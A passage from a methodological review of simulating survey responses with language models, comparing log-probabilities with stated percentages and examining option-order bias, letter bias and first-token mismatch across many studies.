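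The wording of the persona prompt may also have put log-probabilities at a disadvantage. When a prompt asks for a single answer "from a group of Democrats", the group's most common answer is a reasonable response, so the model should concentrate its probability on that answer. A prompt that describes one randomly chosen Democrat would be a fairer test of whether the probabilities match the share of Democrats who give each answer.

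### People guessing what others think

Meister and colleagues also asked crowd workers to estimate the distributions and collected four estimates for each question. They left out GlobalOpinionQA because they could not expect the workers to know public opinion in many countries, so the human score can be compared only with model scores on the other two datasets.

| Source of the estimate | Average total variation distance |
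|---|---|
| GPT-4, stated percentages | 0.204 |
| Opus, stated percentages | 0.219 |
| Llama 3 70B, stated percentages | 0.225 |
| Haiku, stated percentages | 0.235 |
| GPT-4, sequence of 30 answers | 0.237 |
| Human guessers | 0.250 |
| GPT-3.5, stated percentages | 0.259 |
| Uniform baseline | about 0.30 |

The last row is calculated from the overall scores, which are plain averages across the three datasets. Subtracting the GlobalOpinionQA part leaves about 0.30 for the baseline. It leaves 0.46 to 0.58 for raw log-probabilities, which is far worse than the human guesses.

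Beating the crowd workers is a modest achievement. People are known to be poor judges of what the other political party believes, and Meister and colleagues note that nobody would base a social science survey on participants' guesses about each other. But no method could have achieved an average distance close to zero on the book questions, because each group contributed only about 18 ratings per book. With so few people, even a perfect forecast would have an average distance of about 0.15.

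The real examples in the few-shot prompt improved the estimates of the human guessers and of every model except GPT-3.5. The examples also reduced stereotyping. With only a persona prompt, the models estimated that 25% of Democrats were "very likely" to read the average book and 13% were "very unlikely", while the real shares were 12% and 33%.

### Eight methods on four surveys

The models in that comparison date from 2023 and 2024, and only three of them provided log-probabilities. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *Survey Response Generation*, with 32 million simulated answers. They used ten post-trained, open-weight models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The ten include two models counted twice because they were run both with and without reasoning.

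The surveys were the 2016 American National Election Studies, German election surveys from 2017 and 2025, and a 2021 Pew survey about social and cultural change. The researchers described one real respondent at a time, rather than a group, and had the model predict that person's answer. They then averaged the predictions within groups, such as women or the residents of one state, and compared each average with the group's real answers.

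This design suits log-probabilities better. Even if a model puts almost all its probability on Clinton for each Democrat and on Trump for each Republican, the average over all respondents can still be close to the real result.

Three of the eight methods use token probabilities. The standard one takes them from the first token of the reply, the second allows only the tokens of valid options, and the third takes the probabilities after a fixed opening, "My answer is". Of the other five, one has the model make a restricted choice, one has it reason in writing before making a restricted choice, and one has it state percentages for each respondent. In the last two, the model first answers freely and then converts its answer into either one option or percentages.

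The researchers used a regression to estimate how much each method changed the distance from the survey relative to first-token probabilities, holding the model and option format constant. In the table, a negative number means a smaller distance, and so a better fit, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference. The three election columns use total variation distance, and the Pew column uses Wasserstein distance.

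| Method | US election 2016 | German election 2017 | German election 2025 | Pew 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token, valid options only | +0.105* | +0.044 | −0.069 | +0.008 |
| After "My answer is" | +0.049 | −0.120* | −0.202* | +0.002 |
| Restricted choice | +0.045 | −0.165* | −0.287* | +0.012* |
| Restricted choice after reasoning | +0.061* | −0.197* | −0.312* | −0.010* |
| Stated percentages | −0.028 | −0.219* | −0.296* | −0.016* |
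| Free answer, then one option | +0.072* | −0.174* | −0.306* | −0.001 |
| Free answer, then percentages | +0.038 | −0.216* | −0.319* | −0.006 |

In the German surveys, first-token probabilities were much less accurate than percentages stated by the model. For the regression's reference case, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the options written out in full, first-token probabilities had a distance of 0.578 from the 2025 survey results. Asking the model to state percentages would reduce this to 0.282. The models are very unlikely to have seen the 2025 results in training, so memorization can hardly explain the improvement.

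The exception is the 2016 US election, where no method had a significantly smaller total variation distance than first-token probabilities, and three had a significantly larger one. Stated percentages had a small but significant advantage (0.040) on another measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. *Out of One, Many* reported its early success with log-probabilities for the same election, so that result was not specific to GPT-3.

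It is hard to say why the two countries differ so much, because Ahnert and colleagues did not separately vary the number of answer options, the language, and the party system. The US question had three options, while the German questions had nine or ten. In the Pew survey, the differences between methods were small in absolute terms, but the reference distance was only 0.070, and stated percentages reduced it by 0.016.

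First-token probabilities were also weaker at predicting individuals' answers, even in the 2016 election. The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, averaged so that each option counted equally. Restricted choice raised this score by 0.148 from a reference value of 0.343. A method can therefore get a group's shares about right but often be wrong about who gave which answer, which matters when filling in particular respondents' missing answers.

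The researchers also checked whether a model's prediction for a person stayed the same when they removed the option letters or reversed the order of the options. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement among models with 32 billion parameters or more was 0.27 for first-token probabilities, 0.60 for stated percentages and 0.74 for restricted choice.

Written reasoning did not reliably help. The two Qwen models sometimes did worse with it, and it took far more computing time. Ahnert and colleagues recommend against all three token-probability methods and suggest that researchers first try restricted formats, in which they include stated percentages.

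That advice is sound for post-trained models of this kind. Neither this study nor the one by Meister and colleagues tested base models, which are the models the argument from training applies to. Suh and colleagues did test base models, with mixed results, but there was no version of the same test using stated percentages for comparison. Base models may also follow a request for percentages poorly.

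### Corrected log-probabilities against stated percentages

The best recent evidence in favour of log-probabilities comes from Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* They express a model's accuracy as the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would give an equally accurate estimate. If θₖ is the true share for option k and qₖ is the model's estimate, the model's worth in respondents is

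r = V / G

where V is the average over questions of Σₖ θₖ(1 − θₖ), and G is the average of Σₖ (qₖ − θₖ)². V is the expected squared error from asking one random person, and asking n people divides it by n. On a question that splits people 60/40, a worth of 7 corresponds to a typical error of about 19 percentage points per option, and a worth of 23 to about 10 points.

The study covers 16 models and 961 questions from seven survey programmes. The researchers prompted 13 models to output percentages. They used log-probabilities for the three smallest, OLMo-3-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, because these had trouble producing well-calibrated percentages. They tested both methods on Qwen3.5-9B.

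| Model | Raw log-probabilities | Rescaled log-probabilities | Stated percentages | Rescaled stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 1.8 | 6.2 | not reported | not reported |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.9 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 6.5 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 1.3 | 7.1 | not reported | not reported |

The uniform baseline was worth 4.4 respondents, so raw log-probabilities did worse than an uninformed guess in all three models, as they did in the models that Meister and colleagues tested. After rescaling, Qwen's log-probabilities did slightly better than its stated percentages.

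Unlike the earlier prompt, this one addresses the model as one member of the population, lists the options with letters and asks for a single letter. This probably helps because the model doesn't have to give one answer on behalf of a whole group. Bang and colleagues also asked each question with the options in forward and reverse order and averaged the results, so even Qwen's raw score of 3.9 came from a more careful procedure than reading the option letters' probabilities once.

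The rescaling uses one constant, a temperature, to flatten the distribution and another to adjust the probability of options such as "Don't know" and "Refused", which the models chose too rarely. To score the predictions for each survey programme, the researchers fitted both constants on the other six. This is a much fairer test than fitting a temperature to the same answers used for scoring. It is also closer to practice, where a researcher has old surveys but no answers yet to the new one.

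The result shows that log-probabilities can be competitive after correction, at least in a small model, but not that they are better. The 95% interval for the 7.0 for corrected log-probabilities is 6 to 8, which includes the 6.5 for rescaled stated percentages. The two methods also tended to err in the same direction on the same questions (their errors had a correlation of 0.84), so they seem to draw on much the same information.

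We also can't extend the result to the strongest models, because their log-probabilities weren't available to test. The stated percentages of the eleven GPT and Claude models were worth between 9.6 and 23.2 respondents before rescaling and between 10.2 and 21.7 after. These percentages needed almost no rescaling, whereas the small models' log-probabilities were useless without it.

The choice of method also matters less here than the choice of model. Switching from stated percentages to corrected log-probabilities raised what Qwen3.5-9B was worth from 5.7 respondents to 7.0, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 23.2. Combining all 16 models raised the figure only to 24.8, because their errors are largely the same.

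Including real answers in the prompt helped much more, as it did in the few-shot tests of 2024. On 246 questions from weekly US polls conducted after the models were trained, Claude Fable 5.2's estimates were as accurate as a sample of 31 respondents when the prompt contained no real answers. The equivalent sample rose to 38 respondents when the prompt included the results of three other questions from the same poll, and to 50 when it included the results of half the poll. When the model estimated a subgroup's answers, adding the whole population's result to the prompt raised the equivalent sample from 27 members of the subgroup to 163.

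### Describing a population or simulating its members

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared repeated sampling with stated percentages on economic games and a personality questionnaire. In one version, the model answered as one person at a time, and the researchers pooled the answers. In the other, they asked the model a single question about the population, and it stated the whole distribution. They did not test log-probabilities, but the pooled answers show whether describing many different people makes up for the lack of variety in a model's replies.

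Most of the general-purpose models were more accurate on average when they stated the distribution than when their answers were pooled. In the first round of the games, with choices rescaled to run from 0 to 100, the average Wasserstein distance for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 24.9 with pooled answers and 6.5 with a stated distribution. The leading general-purpose models' predictions had only 53% to 70% of the standard deviation of real people's responses.

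The questionnaire results depend on how much information the prompt gives about each person. The table gives Wasserstein distances for two tasks. In one, the prompt for each simulated person contained only demographic details such as age, gender and country. In the other, it contained that person's real answers to other questionnaire items.

| Model | Pooled answers, demographics only | Stated distribution, same task | Pooled answers, with other real answers | Stated distribution, same task |
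|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Centaur-70B | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

When the prompts contained only demographics, the three general-purpose models did about twice as well by stating the distribution as by simulating individuals. Once the prompts contained real answers, simulating individuals was slightly better. The same was true of 12 of the 13 general-purpose models with results for both methods. A person's other answers make a model's responses vary more than a few demographic details do. The best of these scores were fairly close to the limit set by resampled human data, which had a distance of 0.26.

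Centaur-70B, a model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, shows the opposite pattern. It was much better at simulating individuals than at describing the population. Across all nine tasks, it ranked second with pooled answers and last with stated distributions. This fits the argument from training, because Centaur learned to predict one person's choice at a time. The advantage of stated percentages therefore seems to come from how general-purpose chatbots are trained, and it may not hold for models trained on human responses.

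Bang and colleagues made a similar comparison on survey questions, using a panel of 16 simulated people instead of a single estimate. For the two stronger models, the panel took more work and was less accurate than the model's stated percentages. Claude Fable 5.2's panel was as accurate as a sample of 22.0 respondents, compared with 23.2 for its stated percentages. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the figures were 16.0 and 20.3. Qwen3.5-9B did slightly better with the panel, at 7.5 compared with 7.0 for its corrected log-probabilities.

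Stated percentages have the advantage of changing little when a researcher repeats the request, but this stability does not show that they are accurate. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine open-weight models how likely various travellers were to choose each of 300 US airports. Each model's top destinations soon stabilised over repeated requests. However, different sizes of Llama named the same top five destinations in fewer than 13% of cases, and changing the model altered the distribution more than changing the prompt did. When models give conflicting distributions, at most one can be right, so a model can repeat its answer consistently and still be wrong.

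## Checking for the effect of option letters and option order

When a model puts 70% of its probability on "A. Yes", it may favour the answer "yes", the letter A, or whichever option comes first. A researcher can't tell which from a single prompt, so they have to ask the question again with the options in a different order.

### A test with two options

Suppose a model gives "A" a probability of 70% whatever option A is. With "A. Yes" and "B. No", the result is 70% yes. With "A. No" and "B. Yes", it is 30% yes. The average over the two orders is 50%, but this isn't a prediction that the public is evenly split, because the probabilities contain no information about the question. Someone who ran only the first prompt couldn't have known that.

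A second model gives "yes" 80% in the first order and 60% in the second. The average is 70%, and "yes" is the likelier answer in both orders, so this model does respond to what the options say. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separates the two influences with a pair of formulas. If p₁ is the probability of "yes" when it is option A, and p₂ is its probability when it is option B,

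effect of content = p₁ + p₂ − 1

effect of letter and position = p₁ − p₂

Both scores range from −1 to 1. The first model scores 0 for content and 0.4 for letter and position, while the second scores 0.4 for content and 0.2 for letter and position.

Even after averaging probabilities across option orders, a strong letter preference can obscure what a model has learned about the answer. Suppose a model would put 70% on "yes" if letters had no influence, but being option A multiplies an answer's odds by ten and being option B divides them by ten. The model then gives "yes" 96% in one order and 19% in the other, for an average of 57%. A model that always picks A averages 50%, however much it has learned about the answer. In the idealised 70% example, averaging the log-probabilities and then rescaling gives back the original 70%. *Bits or permutations?* (Khan, L and Misri, 2026) includes this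 among three ways of combining orders, alongside averaging the probabilities and taking a majority vote.

### A-bias and order averaging

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, use a measure called A-bias. They put a question with k options to the model in every possible order, average the probability of the letter "A", and subtract the share it would get from a model with no preference:

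A-bias = (average probability of "A") − 1/k

With four options, a model that always picks A has an A-bias of 0.75, and one that never picks it has −0.25.

Order averaging uses the same prompts but averages the probability of each answer, such as "yes", instead of each letter. Two options have 2 possible orders, four have 24 and six have 720. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran every order for questions with up to six options and at most 5,000 orders for questions with more. For OpenAI's models, they ran at most 50 because of the cost.

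A version that needs fewer prompts rotates the list. Four options need four prompts (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC), and each option appears once in each position. Khan and colleagues show this with an exam question about which items are most useful in a power failure. A small Qwen3 model with heavily compressed weights chose whatever was in position A in all four rotations. Averaged over the rotations, the model still gave 38% to the correct answer, flashlights and batteries, and 24% to the next most likely one. Averaging cancelled out the preference for A, leaving the part of the probability that depended on content.

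Rotation doesn't remove every order effect, because each option keeps mostly the same neighbours. Khan and colleagues compared the average over the four rotations of the original list with the average over the four rotations of the reversed list, using two small Qwen3 models with uncompressed weights. The two averages favoured different answers on 19% and 15% of questions, compared with 42% and 28% for single orders.

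A low A-bias doesn't prove that option order is harmless either. A model that favours A on some questions and D on others can have a low average A-bias and still change its answers often when the options are reordered. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) shows that a common measure of option bias, the standard deviation of how often a model chooses each position, is the product of how often reordering changes the answer and how unevenly the changed answers fall across positions. Researchers should report both factors, since the product can be small when only one of them is small.

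### Letter or position

In the A-bias test the letters stay in alphabetical order, so option A is also the first option. To separate the effects of letter and position, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also shuffled the letters in a further experiment on base models, so that "B. Female" could come before "A. Male". Most models were biased toward both the letter A and the first position on most questions. The letter bias was usually stronger, particularly in small models, and it declined less with model size.

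Researchers suspected that the small models favoured "A" because it often begins English sentences. When they replaced the label "B" with "I", which begins sentences even more often, the small models favoured "I" instead. This is good evidence that part of the probability a model assigns to a letter is unrelated to the survey.

With less distinctive letters as labels, such as R, S and N, the letter effects became somewhat less common, but the position effects became considerably stronger.

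Other models favour other letters. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) summarise an experiment by Zheng and colleagues that used four-option questions with correct answers spread evenly across the letters. LLaMA-30B chose A most often, at 34.6%, and GPT-3.5 chose C most often, at 32.3%. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues also report that telling a model the options are in random order does not remove the bias.

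### The census study

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues applied these tests to 25 multiple-choice questions from the 2019 American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year. The questions cover topics such as sex, education, health insurance, employment and income. About 3.2 million people answered the survey, so sampling error is negligible. The researchers tested 43 models with between 110 million and 175 billion parameters, including base models such as GPT-2, GPT-3 and Llama 3, and post-trained models such as GPT-4. They read the probabilities of the option letters as Santurkar and colleagues did.

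They first kept the answer options in the census's order. People's answers to the question about sex divide almost evenly, while nearly everyone answers "no" when asked whether the person has given birth in the past 12 months. A base model that had learned even roughly how Americans live should spread its probability across the options on the first question and concentrate it on "no" on the second. But the models' distributions had similar entropy on both questions. Entropy depended mainly on model size, with larger models giving more even distributions whatever the question.

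All 43 models had substantial A-bias. It was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, many of which put nearly all their probability on one letter, and post-training made little difference. The bias was large enough to reverse a conclusion about GPT-2. With the options in the census's order, GPT-2 seemed to represent a population with too many men, but reversing the two options would have made it seem to represent one with too many women.

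After averaging over option orders, the base models' answers were close to uniform on every question, regardless of model size. The differences between large and small models had come almost entirely from option letters and order. The smallest models' probabilities may have held little information about the census, or an overwhelming letter preference may have hidden that information, since averaging then produces an even distribution. The first explanation is more likely for larger base models with a weaker letter preference.

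After averaging, post-trained models spread their answers less evenly across the options, but the answers were not consistently closer to the census. Post-training clearly reduced the distance to the census only in the largest models, above about 70 billion parameters. GPT-4 came closest, but its distribution was nearer to the census than to uniform on only 6 of the 25 questions.

This figure shows that GPT-4's answers were much too even, but not that GPT-4 did worse than the uniform baseline on 19 questions. It compares the model's distance from the census with its distance from uniform, and an estimate can be closer to uniform than to the census and still be more accurate than the uniform baseline. Suppose 90% of people answer "no" and the model gives "no" 65%. The model is 15 points from an even split and 25 points from the census, so it counts as closer to uniform. But the even split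 is 40 points from the census, so the model's estimate is better.

The choice of prompt doesn't seem to explain the findings. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues got very similar results when they tried eight other prompts on the models with public weights, including prompts that named the survey, asked the model to answer as a member of a US household, or copied the interview format of *Out of One, Many*.

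They also had models fill in the whole questionnaire, one question at a time, with the earlier answers in the prompt. For every model, a classifier could tell the resulting records from real census records with more than 90% accuracy, whether or not the option order was randomized. *Out of One, Many* had tested an easier task, in which the model predicted one of a real person's answers from the others. A model can do fairly well at that and still be unable to produce a realistic population without real answers to work from.

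Newer models probably contain more information about how people answer than these models did, since even the small newer models in Bang and colleagues' study beat the uniform baseline after correction.

### Why models seem to agree with evenly divided groups

If a model's answers are nearly uniform, its alignment score depends mostly on which group the researcher compares it to. Suppose a model gives 50% to each answer of a yes-or-no question, while one group splits 55/45 and another splits 80/20. The model scores 0.95 for the first group and 0.70 for the second, although the model has no information about either.

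Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern throughout their census data, treating each US state as a group. Models had the lowest divergence from the states whose answers were most evenly spread across the options, and the ranking of states was much the same for every model. They found the same trend in the Pew questions from OpinionQA, with 60 demographic groups, and in the international surveys from GlobalOpinionQA, with about 60 countries.

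This undermines the earlier claim that base models best represent people with lower incomes and moderate views. In the Pew data, people with lower incomes spread their answers more evenly across the options than any other income group, and moderates do so more than any other political group. People aged 65 and over and widowed people, whom OpinionQA found to be poorly represented, spread their answers least evenly of any age group and marital status. A model trained on no text by or about any of these people could have produced the same ranking, so the ranking is not evidence of whose writing was in the training text.

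OpenAI's feedback-tuned models had seemed closer to liberal, educated and wealthy people. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that this shift could also be an artefact of letter and order preferences, but the evidence for this is weaker. They did not run OpenAI's models on the Pew questions because of the cost, and an evenness effect cannot directly explain the scores of text-davinci-003, which put nearly all its probability on one option. In their tests, three large post-trained models (Llama 2 70B Chat and two Llama 3 models) did not follow the evenness trend on the Pew questions before averaging over option orders. The finding about liberal opinion is therefore unconfirmed but not refuted, and repeating the test with shuffled options would be a simple way to check it.

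A researcher can guard against the problem by computing the uniform baseline's score for each group and reporting how much higher the model scores. In the 50/50 example, the baseline also scores 0.95 and 0.70, so the difference is zero for both groups.

### Order effects in people

The order of options also affects people's answers. Those who read a questionnaire tend to favour early options (primacy), while those who hear the options read aloud tend to favour late ones (recency). If models showed the same effects, a survey simulation might reproduce the order effects in human data.

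*Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea on nine models by changing questions in ways known to affect people, including reversing the options. The researchers counted sampled answers instead of reading log-probabilities. Reversing the options significantly changed the answers of seven models, three in one direction and four in the other, so at least some moved the opposite way from people. Overall, the models did not reliably reproduce human response effects. Their answers also changed in response to edits that people mostly ignore. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed no significant effect of option order, but its answers changed significantly when the researchers scrambled letters in the middle of words.

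Later work found a more consistent direction for the order effect. In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) asked nine post-trained models 62 World Values Survey questions, running each version of a question 25 times. All nine models chose a given answer more often when it came last than when it came first. The increase ranged from 5% to more than twentyfold (in Llama-3.1-8B). The options were labeled with numbers, so the study could not have detected a preference for the letter A.

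Robustness also differed greatly between models. Reversing the options left the distribution of answers exactly the same on 69% of questions for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 50% for Llama-3.3-70B and none for Llama-3.2-1B.

Rupprecht and colleagues compare this recency effect to the one found in people during spoken interviews. The direction is similar, but the effect is usually larger in models. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that reversing the response scale moved models' average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 0.8 of a step on a five-point scale, and describes the effects in human surveys as generally modest. A model that favours the last option twenty times too often is therefore not usefully reproducing the human effect.

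### When averaging changes the question

Order averaging estimates what a model would answer if the order didn't matter. This is the right estimate to compare with a survey that showed its options in random order. But many surveys use one fixed order, and their published shares include whatever effect that order had on people. Hou and Wang point out that averaging over arbitrary orders then estimates something different from what the survey measured. If a survey did randomise its options, they recommend comparing the order effect in people with that in the model.

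*Stance Drift* (2026) argues for keeping the conventional order, from agreement to disagreement, because the effects of that order are part of how people normally communicate. When the study reversed the order as a check, its summary score changed only from 0.570 to 0.584.

Keeping the survey's order is sensible when the check gives such good results. When it doesn't, there is little reason to keep that order, since the model's order effect may be much larger than the human one or go in the opposite direction. Averaging over orders leaves out the human order effect, which is usually a small error, but it removes a model error that can be very large.

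Rotating the options of a scale such as "A great deal, A fair amount, Not too much, Not at all" produces lists that start in the middle, which no survey would use and which may confuse a model. Many researchers therefore use only the original order and its reverse, as Bang and colleagues did. But this puts only the two ends of the scale in the first position. Suppose a model always gives A 70% and the other three letters 10% each. Averaged over the original order and its reverse, its answers are 40%, 10%, 10% and 40%, which looks like a polarised public. Averaging over all four rotations would give 25% for each option. If the two methods disagree this much, a researcher should not interpret the probability at the ends of the scale as extreme opinion.

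Not all survey questions have this difficulty. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) reports that only about 40% of OpinionQA's answer sets form a clear scale. Researchers can freely shuffle answers that have no natural order, such as religions. Merzlyakova and colleagues tested six orders per question, combining rotations with reversals, which is a reasonable compromise between covering more orders and limiting the number of model runs.

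### Models from 2025 and 2026

Order effects persist in recent models, although their size now varies widely. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, tested models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on questions of fact and opinion. They measured consistency as the share of prompt versions that produced a model's most common answer to a question. Changing the order of the options reduced consistency far more than any other change.

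| Change to the prompt | Consistency on factual questions | Consistency on opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Labels of the options | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Paraphrased instruction | 0.938 | 0.888 |

The larger effect on opinion questions is a problem for survey work. The effect may be smaller on factual questions because a model often has strong evidence for one answer, which outweighs its bias toward an option's position. The evidence is more balanced for opinion questions, so a small bias can decide the answer.

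*Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) swapped options A and B in questions about social stereotypes and counted how often the chosen answer changed. The table gives the range across eleven question categories.

| Model | Answers that changed after the swap |
|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 0.1–2.1% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 2.5–6.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 14.4–27.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning switched off | 17.9–26.7% |
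| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.2–67.2% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 38.3–72.6% |

Neither a larger model nor reasoning guaranteed stable answers. Qwen3.5-9B changed its answers more often than the smaller Qwen3.5-4B, and was more stable with its reasoning switched off. A researcher therefore needs to test the exact model and settings that the study will use.

The leading commercial models are often less affected by option order, but not on every topic. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) randomised the order of its options and found that a GPT model chose the second of two options 61.8% of the time on arms control but 49.9% of the time on nuclear proliferation. A Gemini model was close to 50% on both. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found mostly small order effects, except in GPT-5 mini, which favoured the first option by up to 15.8 percentage points when restating its view in an open format and the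 last option by up to 23.3 points when answering yes or no. A correction estimated with one question format could therefore make the results worse in another.

These tests of commercial models record only which answer a model chooses. A model can choose the same answer in both orders while its probability for that answer moves from 95% to 55%. The tests would miss this shift, but it would matter a great deal to someone using the probabilities as population shares.

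Shuffling the options also can't remove a bias toward or against agreeing. Huang tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 configurations on moral dilemmas, asking both whether the model approved of an action and whether it opposed it. The form of the question measurably biased every configuration in at least one way. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, the total yes–no effect was −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1. Of this, −0.70 came from avoiding the word "yes" and −0.21 from favouring the last option, so changing the order would have corrected less than a quarter of the total effect.

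GPT-5.6 Luna, also without reasoning, showed almost no yes–no effect on the usual test. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels and varied their order, the model still favoured the affirmative answer by 0.42, whether the question asked about approval or opposition. Reversing the options doesn't cancel out a preference for the affirmative answer, so for agree-or-disagree questions researchers need to reverse the statement as well.

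## Checking whether the first token matches the written answer

Researchers who use first-token probabilities assume that the reply starts with an option letter, but chatbots often start with something else. Averaging over option orders doesn't fix this problem.

A model's log-probability distribution may not match its own written answers, whether or not those answers resemble people's. If it doesn't, a poor score against a survey is weak evidence of how the model would have answered the survey in writing.

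### How the two can differ

A post-trained model may begin its response with "I", "My", "Based on" or the start of a refusal, and the option letters then share the remaining probability. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi et al., 2025) calls this misalignment. It also describes misinterpretation, where the first token is an option letter but isn't meant as an answer, like the "A" in "A possible answer could be C".

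In an invented example, a model puts 96% of its first-token probability on words and only 4% on the four option letters.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probability | 2.4% | 1.0% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| After rescaling | 60% | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Answers in replies that begin with words | 10% | 60% | 20% | 10% |
| Answers in all replies | 12.0% | 58.6% | 19.6% | 9.8% |

The rescaled probabilities look like an ordinary distribution, but they describe only one reply in 25. A has the highest rescaled probability, while most of the written answers are B. The total variation distance between the second row and the last is 0.48.

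A simple rule gives the size of this error. Suppose the letters hold a share m of the probability, every reply that begins with a letter means that letter, and the software draws replies according to the unmodified probabilities. Then

distance from all written answers = (1 − m) × distance from the answers in worded replies

In the example, that is 0.96 × 0.50 = 0.48. The last factor can't exceed 1, so the error can't exceed 1 − m. If the letters have 98% of the probability, the rescaled distribution is within 2 percentage points of the written answers. If they have 4%, it could be off by as much as 96 points, and the only way to measure the error is to read the worded replies.

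### Tests on models from 2023 and early 2024

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured the mismatch on 414 OpinionQA questions about public issues. They used six post-trained models: Llama 2 Chat in three sizes, two versions of Mistral 7B, and Mixtral. For each question, they compared the letter with the highest first-token probability with the option the model chose in its written reply. They identified the written choice with a classifier trained on hand-labelled replies, which was 99% accurate. Searching the text for an option letter was only 55% accurate.

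Among the Llama models, the mismatch rate fell with model size, from 66.2% of questions for the smallest to 13.3% for the largest. Refusals were a major cause. The smallest model refused to answer 51.4% of the time, and the largest less than 10%. But a considerable share of the mismatches did not involve refusals.

For five of the six models, the mismatch fell as the instructions became stricter, from asking the model to select one option to telling it to start with a single letter. Adding a sample question that ended in "Answer: C" backfired. The largest Llama model then chose C as its first token about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% under the strictest instruction, while its written answers were more evenly spread. When the researchers changed the sample answer to "A/B/C", both the first tokens and the written answers shifted towards A and B.

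Some replies contained no single answer to compare with the first token. For example, one model chose both "A little more positively" and "A lot more positively" when asked how other countries viewed the United States now that Joe Biden was president.

These mismatch rates are based only on top choices, so they don't measure how far apart the two distributions are. If a model's first-token probabilities are 51% A and 49% B, and its written answers would be 49% A and 51% B, the top choices differ even though the distributions are almost identical.

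The sequel, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), used MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. The mismatch ranged from 10.2% for Mistral 7B to 56.8% for Google's Gemma 7B. Gemma usually began by repeating the word "Answer:", so its answer letter was the third token. It got 50.8% of the questions right when judged by its written answers, but only 30.2% when judged by its first token, not much better than the 25% expected from guessing.

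Gemma's written answers also changed less when the researchers shuffled the options. Their entropy across orders averaged 0.56, compared with 0.87 for the first-token choices. For Mistral, which usually began its answers with a letter, both figures were 0.52. Some of the order effects in first-token probabilities may therefore come from reading a token that did not contain the model's answer. Reading the second token for Llama and the third for Gemma made the results only slightly more stable.

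All these models are now obsolete, and their mismatch rates are no guide to how often the problem occurs in current ones.

### Close agreement on World Values Survey questions

*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* tested four somewhat newer models: GLM-4-9B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers drew 100 replies to each prompt at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unmodified, and compared the answer counts with the first-token probabilities. They measured similarity as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The mean score was 0.980 and the median 0.996, and the averages for individual models ranged from 0.960 to 0.992.

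The median is about as high as it could be. Even if the two methods agreed perfectly, chance variation in 100 draws would lower the score to about 0.995 on a question with four options and fairly spread answers. The mean is less reassuring, because the score falls slowly as the gap between the methods grows. On a question with two options, it is still about 0.98 when one method gives an option 60% and the other gives it 43%. The methods therefore agreed very closely on most questions, but some questions must have had much larger gaps.

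The prompt probably explains much of the difference from the 2024 results. It included three sample exchanges in which the whole reply was a single letter. All three asked for the sum of 1 and 1, with the correct answer in a different position each time, so they showed the format without favouring a letter or an opinion. Each prompt also described a person for the model to answer as, which may have made refusals less likely. The study compared whole distributions, so a near-tie between two options couldn't count as a complete mismatch. It didn't vary these conditions separately, and its conclusion covers only questionnaires with fixed options.

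The same study shows that first-token probabilities can closely match a model's written answers without closely matching people's answers. Qwen2.5-7B's first-token probabilities had a similarity of at least 0.960 to its written answers but, on the same scale, only 0.539 to real people's answers. For GLM-4-9B, the most accurate of the nine models in the main experiment, the similarity to people's answers was 0.739.

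### Reporting the unassigned probability

In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show how much rescaling can hide when most of the probability is unassigned, meaning it goes to tokens other than the answer options. In their prompt, they quote an exam question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and then ask how many of 100 readers would answer correctly, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the options.

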